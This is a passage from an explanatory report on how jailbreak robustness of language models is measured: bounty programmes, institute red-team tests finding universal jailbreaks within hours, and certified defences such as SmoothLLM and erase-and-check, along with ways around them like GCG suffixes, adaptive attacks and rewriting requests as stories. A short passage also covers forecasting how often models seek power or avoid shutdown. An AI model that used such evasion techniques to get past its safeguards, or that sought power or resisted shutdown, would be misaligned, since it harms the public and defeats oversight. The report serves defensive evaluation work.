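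In other ways the testers had it easier than real attackers. They knew the design, and they learned from the judge which answers were good, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. A bounty may therefore either underestimate or overestimate what real attackers could do.

The two-stage system provides the clearest evidence that a bounty can miss a weakness. Participants made 569,000 queries, but none found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty correctly showed that its participants seldom succeeded, but it could not establish that no universal jailbreak existed.

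Such programmes are still more informative than an attack with no track record. Nearly the same procedure found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in the earlier design, so the testers could evidently break filters of this kind. The earlier design in effect served as a positive control for the later ones, but an imperfect one, because the newer filters may have weaknesses that take different skills to exploit.

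### Tests of the 2026 models

Expert teams have usually had much better access than bounty hunters. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without certain guardrails, internal policy documents and the monitoring models' written reasoning. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others one at a time. The time the testers took therefore measures how long a well-informed specialist needs, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer.

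In spring 2026, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. The time is close to the seven hours for the earlier model, but that test concerned biology, so the similar times do not show whether safeguards have stopped improving.

The pattern continued with GPT-5.6. According to a summary of the model's system card by Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

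*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), an outside assessment by the research organisation FAR.AI, looks more favourable. It estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed to reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it tested all four under identical conditions, its success against two of them shows that its methods work on at least some current models, though they may not have been strong enough for the other two. The government testers had already jailbroken GPT-5.6 repeatedly, although that was before OpenAI blocked the attacks they reported.

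OpenAI's own testers could read the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which customers can see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on a standard benchmark, but new searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. One part of the automated search took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips.

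OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 such hours for GPT-5.6. Astra's lower figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacker models, so Astra did not necessarily receive less testing.

OpenAI's comparisons between its own models need similar care. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts for OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models. If OpenAI built the cyber set in the same way, some of the gap comes from how it chose the prompts.

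Outsiders can check little of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. The trends report does not name the models that took 10 minutes and 7 hours to break. *The New York Times*, whose article The Star carried, agreed not to name the system it had watched testers break. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report and omits details that could help attackers. There are good safety reasons for all this secrecy, but it prevents readers from learning whether the published tests are typical of those conducted.

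### Bans, monitoring and patches

A real attacker who keeps triggering the filters risks losing their account. Anthropic notes that in practice it could investigate such users and update the filters if it found a weakness, but it did neither during the public challenge. In the earlier bounty, the researchers counted people as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, which might draw attention to an ordinary customer. Deployed systems are therefore harder to attack than these tests suggest, at least for someone who cannot easily open new accounts.

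The same measures also hinder outside evaluators. A ban can end a test before it produces a result, as happened to the researchers who wanted to run IHO on OpenAI's models. Less obviously, the system may change in response to the test. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk, so an evaluator who sends hundreds of attacks from one account may measure that policy and overstate the model's robustness for a new user.

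Developers can avoid this by exempting testers from enforcement, as OpenAI did for the UK institute. The test then covers the model and its filters but not the monitoring. To learn how much protection the monitoring adds, someone would have to attack the system without an exemption and record how far they got before the company stopped them.

A developer who learns of a jailbreak will normally block it, so the time testers took to find it applies only to the unpatched version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version held up. The model that people actually used may therefore take longer than six hours to jailbreak, but nobody measured how long.

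Running the reported attack again shows only whether the patch stops that attack. Estimating how long it now takes to find a jailbreak requires a new search, preferably by people who will not simply try variations of the old method. Even then, the testers will have learned from the previous round. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated systems too. If a team needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak in each of two successive years, the safeguards have probably improved, because the team has become better at finding jailbreaks.

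### Is it enough to make jailbreaks expensive?

OpenAI considers it likely that any model based on deep learning has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. It reasons that an attacker pursuing biological weapons would need repeated, specific help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can wear the attacker down even if some answers get through.

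Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Their best tester obtained fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60 per cent chance of such an answer at each step of a project. The chance of getting one at all of ten steps is then

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, as the researchers point out. An attacker who can get the missing steps from a textbook or another model would do much better.

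The UK AI Security Institute also argues that as a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to build into models, somebody will eventually offer it without safeguards. In its view, strong defences on the leading models can delay that point and give governments and others time to prepare.

Critics object to the focus on universal jailbreaks. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty made them the goal, since a method that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial successes and published them, but its headline result doesn't include them. A partial jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs only one piece of information.

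In cybersecurity, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, that defending a system involves much of the same work as attacking it, so a model that can write secure code can also help someone looking for weaknesses. OpenAI partly accepts this, since its stated aim for GPT-5.6 was to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of how much harm people can do with requests the model is meant to answer.

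Even where a jailbreak is necessary, only the person who discovers it has to put in the full effort. The UK testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older of their two models because someone else had already published the attack. Whether the difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects the public therefore depends on how quickly the jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. A test that stops at the first success does not measure either of these.

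## Can robustness be shown without relying on a failed attack?

Testers leave nearly all possible inputs untried, however long they attack a model. Two kinds of evidence do not rely on failed attacks. A certificate is a proof that no input within a stated set jailbreaks the model, including inputs nobody has tried. A statistical estimate gives the probability of a failure too rare to observe directly.

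### Randomised smoothing

Most certificates for large networks use randomised smoothing, a method from research on image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. Two similar inputs produce mostly the same noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much, whatever the model does.

For images, the noise usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the classifier labels a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies correctly. For any picture at a straight-line distance $d$ from the original, the share is then at least

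$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p_A$ is 0.99, a change of size $\sigma$ leaves at least 91 per cent of the copies with the right label, so a majority vote still gives the right answer.

For text, the noise can hide tokens instead. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use this to certify a detector, a model that decides whether a prompt is harmful. The noise hides each token with probability $\beta$. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens and the noise happens to hide all of them, the original and the altered prompt look identical. This happens with probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the other copies of the altered prompt. If it flagged a share $p_A$ of the copies of the original, it therefore flags at least

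$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the copies of the altered one. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the guaranteed share is 24 per cent after one changed token, 5 per cent after two and 0.6 per cent after three. After four, there is no guarantee at all.

A majority vote would certify nothing in this example. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by treating a prompt as harmful if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looked harmful. They tuned this cutoff on ordinary prompts, but did not separately measure how many harmless prompts it would block. In a test on part of their results, raising the cutoff to one in ten reduced the average number of certified changes to zero.

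With the low cutoff and a million noisy copies per prompt, the certificate for a GPT-4o detector covered about two changed tokens on average. The certificate for a Llama 3 detector covered about 6.5 when the attacker could not change the first ten tokens and the prompt ended in padding that the attacker could overwrite. Both numbers are far below the 20 or so tokens in a typical GCG suffix.

Certificates of this kind cannot be much larger for short requests, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. According to the researchers' annotations, a request was certain to stay harmful through only 2.1 changes on average. Lengthening each request by repeating it five times raised this limit to 14.6, but the certificates reached only about 6.7.

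### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, apply smoothing to the model's answers rather than to a detector:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a few per cent of the characters in each at random.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Judge which of the answers are jailbroken.
4. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

SmoothLLM works against GCG because changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix usually makes it fail. It cut GCG's success rate from 98 per cent to below 1 per cent on Vicuna, and from 51 per cent to below 1 per cent on Llama 2. Against PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

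The guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption and found that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. On Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3 per cent instead of reaching zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

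In their example, a prompt of 240 characters ends in a suffix of 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. They set $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The chance that at least 6 of the 24 changes fall in the suffix is 97.8 per cent, so

$$\alpha \ge 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93.$$

With ten copies, the formula then gives a chance of more than 99.99 per cent that the vote stops the attack.

That figure is too optimistic, because the formula treats the copies as independent tests of one suffix, whereas Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated $\varepsilon$ from the average success rate over many suffixes. Suppose 5 per cent of suffixes survive any change and the rest survive none. The average would be the same, but the first group would get past the vote every time, and an attacker would look for those suffixes. The certificate therefore still depends on how earlier attacks behaved.

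Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG cannot compute a gradient through random character changes, so they ran it on a smooth approximation of the defence, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. Chen and colleagues instead attacked the complete defended system, trying token swaps without gradients. They succeeded on 32 to 38 per cent of 50 requests, depending on the model. Their judge only checked for refusal phrases, so the true rates may be lower. But they believe the randomness still made their search miss many working suffixes, as it did in early attacks on randomised image defences.

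SmoothLLM also needs $N$ answers for every prompt, and the altered characters make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't assume attacks are fragile. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

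Suppose that the filter flags a certain 12-token request, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix that makes the filter label the whole prompt as safe. With $d = 20$, the last version checked is the original request, which the filter flags. It makes no difference which 20 tokens the attacker chose. For any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens, it follows that

$$\Pr[\text{blocked} \mid P + s] \ge \Pr[\text{filter flags } P],$$

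where $P$ is a request drawn from some collection. The filter's accuracy on plain requests is therefore also the certified accuracy under attack. It was 92 per cent on 520 harmful requests when Llama 2 served as the filter. A small classifier trained for the purpose flagged all 120 of its test requests, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 per cent.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker added up to 20, the procedure needs roughly the following:

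| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than $10^{20}$ |

Even with a limit of six scattered tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt.

Each extra check could also block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 1,800 checks would block 84 per cent of harmless prompts. The actual errors overlapped far more than independent errors would. The small classifier, which was also trained on fragments of safe prompts, passed about 98 per cent of safe prompts when it checked for blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 passed 97 per cent when it checked only for suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

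### Rewritten requests

Erase-and-check is certain to work only if the prompt still contains a request that the filter recognises. If an attacker rewrites the request as a story, erasing parts of the prompt cannot recover the plain version. The attacker can also start from a request that the filter misses, such as one of the 8 per cent that Llama 2 failed to flag.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both defences on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most from public sources and none adapted to the defences. The average success rate was 13.3 per cent without a defence, 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM and 13.2 per cent with erase-and-check, however much of the prompt it erased.

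Some of the results are hard to interpret. With erase-and-check, the attack success rate on one model rose from 0 to 11 per cent. A procedure that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more compliant, so something else must have differed between the two runs. With SmoothLLM, the rate on the model Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 per cent. This could be chance, since Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons, but voting can also help the attacker. If each altered copy has a 30 per cent chance of being refused, a vote among ten copies stops the attack 15 per cent of the time.

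Two papers from 2026 propose further certificates. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates each prompt into a fixed structural part and a part that an attacker may change, and certifies the model against a limited number of changed tokens. It also trains the model to cope with the noise that the defence adds. Gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 84.2 per cent, but this is a measured success rate and not part of the proof. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers another smoothing defence with a guarantee, and it also works on models whose weights are secret. A guarantee for a limited number of changed tokens doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

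### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer may also want to know how often a model will fail on the requests it normally receives, even if failures are too rare to turn up in a test. The searches that Wu and Hilton ran on very small models can estimate such a rate only if they find a failure. Another of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, does not need to find any:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record its internal activity just before it chooses a token.
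2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial records.
4. Count the share of these that would make the model produce the rare output.

With a budget of 65,536 runs, this could give up to about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

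To measure the error, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. On this measure, the decomposition outperformed random sampling but not the searches. All the tests used a single output token and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, so they provide little evidence of how accurate such estimates would be for harmful answers to real requests.

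*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that extrapolation from internal activity tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs. It proposes breaking a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to sample.

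### Forecasting from the worst observed requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues work with full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each request in a small test, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it refuses nearly every time. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of similar requests.

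The prediction relies on a regularity in extreme values. If $Q(n)$ is the probability of a harmful answer that only one request in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more reductions of a third give −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000, or chances of about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent.

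Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the worst of 10,000 to 90,000:

| Measure of accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value | 72% |
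| The same, when predicting from 900 requests to 90,000 | 86% |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% |
| Average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) |

Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so an average error of 50 means that some of the others were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Part of the error is unavoidable because the worst request in a random set depends on chance.

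A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring jailbreaks. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

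All these extrapolations covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### When the attacker chooses the input

Both kinds of estimate describe requests drawn from a fixed distribution $D$, while the formal robustness claim covers every input the threat model allows. For example, suppose one in $10^{12}$ random strings of 20 tokens jailbreaks a model. Random users would almost never type one, but $10^{82}$ of the $10^{94}$ possible strings would still work, and a search like GCG is designed to find them.

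An estimate can be extended to an attacker only with a limit on how differently the attacker behaves. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely to come from the attacker as from $D$, then

$$\Pr_{\text{attacker}}[\text{failure}] \le c \cdot \Pr_D[\text{failure}].$$

If the failure rate is one in a billion and $c = 1{,}000$, a single request from an attacker would succeed at most one time in a million. But an attacker who has found a working string can send it every time, and $D$ may give that string almost no probability, in which case no useful value of $c$ exists.

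A fixed distribution is the right choice when nobody is searching for the worst input. A company that serves billions of ordinary requests needs to know how many will produce a dangerous answer by accident. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts, none of them written to provoke such choices. An attack can be misleading here because it may find a failure too rare to ever occur in use. Forecasts also apply to attackers who keep drawing new prompts from the same source the test used, without learning from the answers.

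### Comparison with a strong attack

A certificate gives an upper limit on vulnerability within the set of inputs it covers, while an attack gives a lower limit. For text, the two limits are still far apart. When Chen and colleagues defended three small models by randomly replacing tokens, their strongest attack succeeded 14 to 18 per cent of the time with a 20-token suffix. Their certificate for a detector with the same kind of noise covered only 6.4 changed tokens on average. The true vulnerability to 20-token suffixes could therefore be anywhere from the measured rate to nearly 100 per cent.

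A certificate can prove a narrow claim that no number of failed attacks could establish. Erase-and-check, for example, proves that no suffix of up to 20 tokens can hide a request that the filter recognises. Developers can use a forecast to predict a failure that no one has seen yet, but the forecast can be wrong by orders of magnitude and depends on future requests resembling those in the test.

A strong attack can test rewritten requests, long conversations and complete products, which existing certificates do not cover. If it succeeds, the developer gets an input to reproduce and study. A failed attack is evidence about how well the model resists attackers who adapt, but only if the attack would probably have found an existing weakness. A forecast from a fixed distribution cannot provide this evidence.
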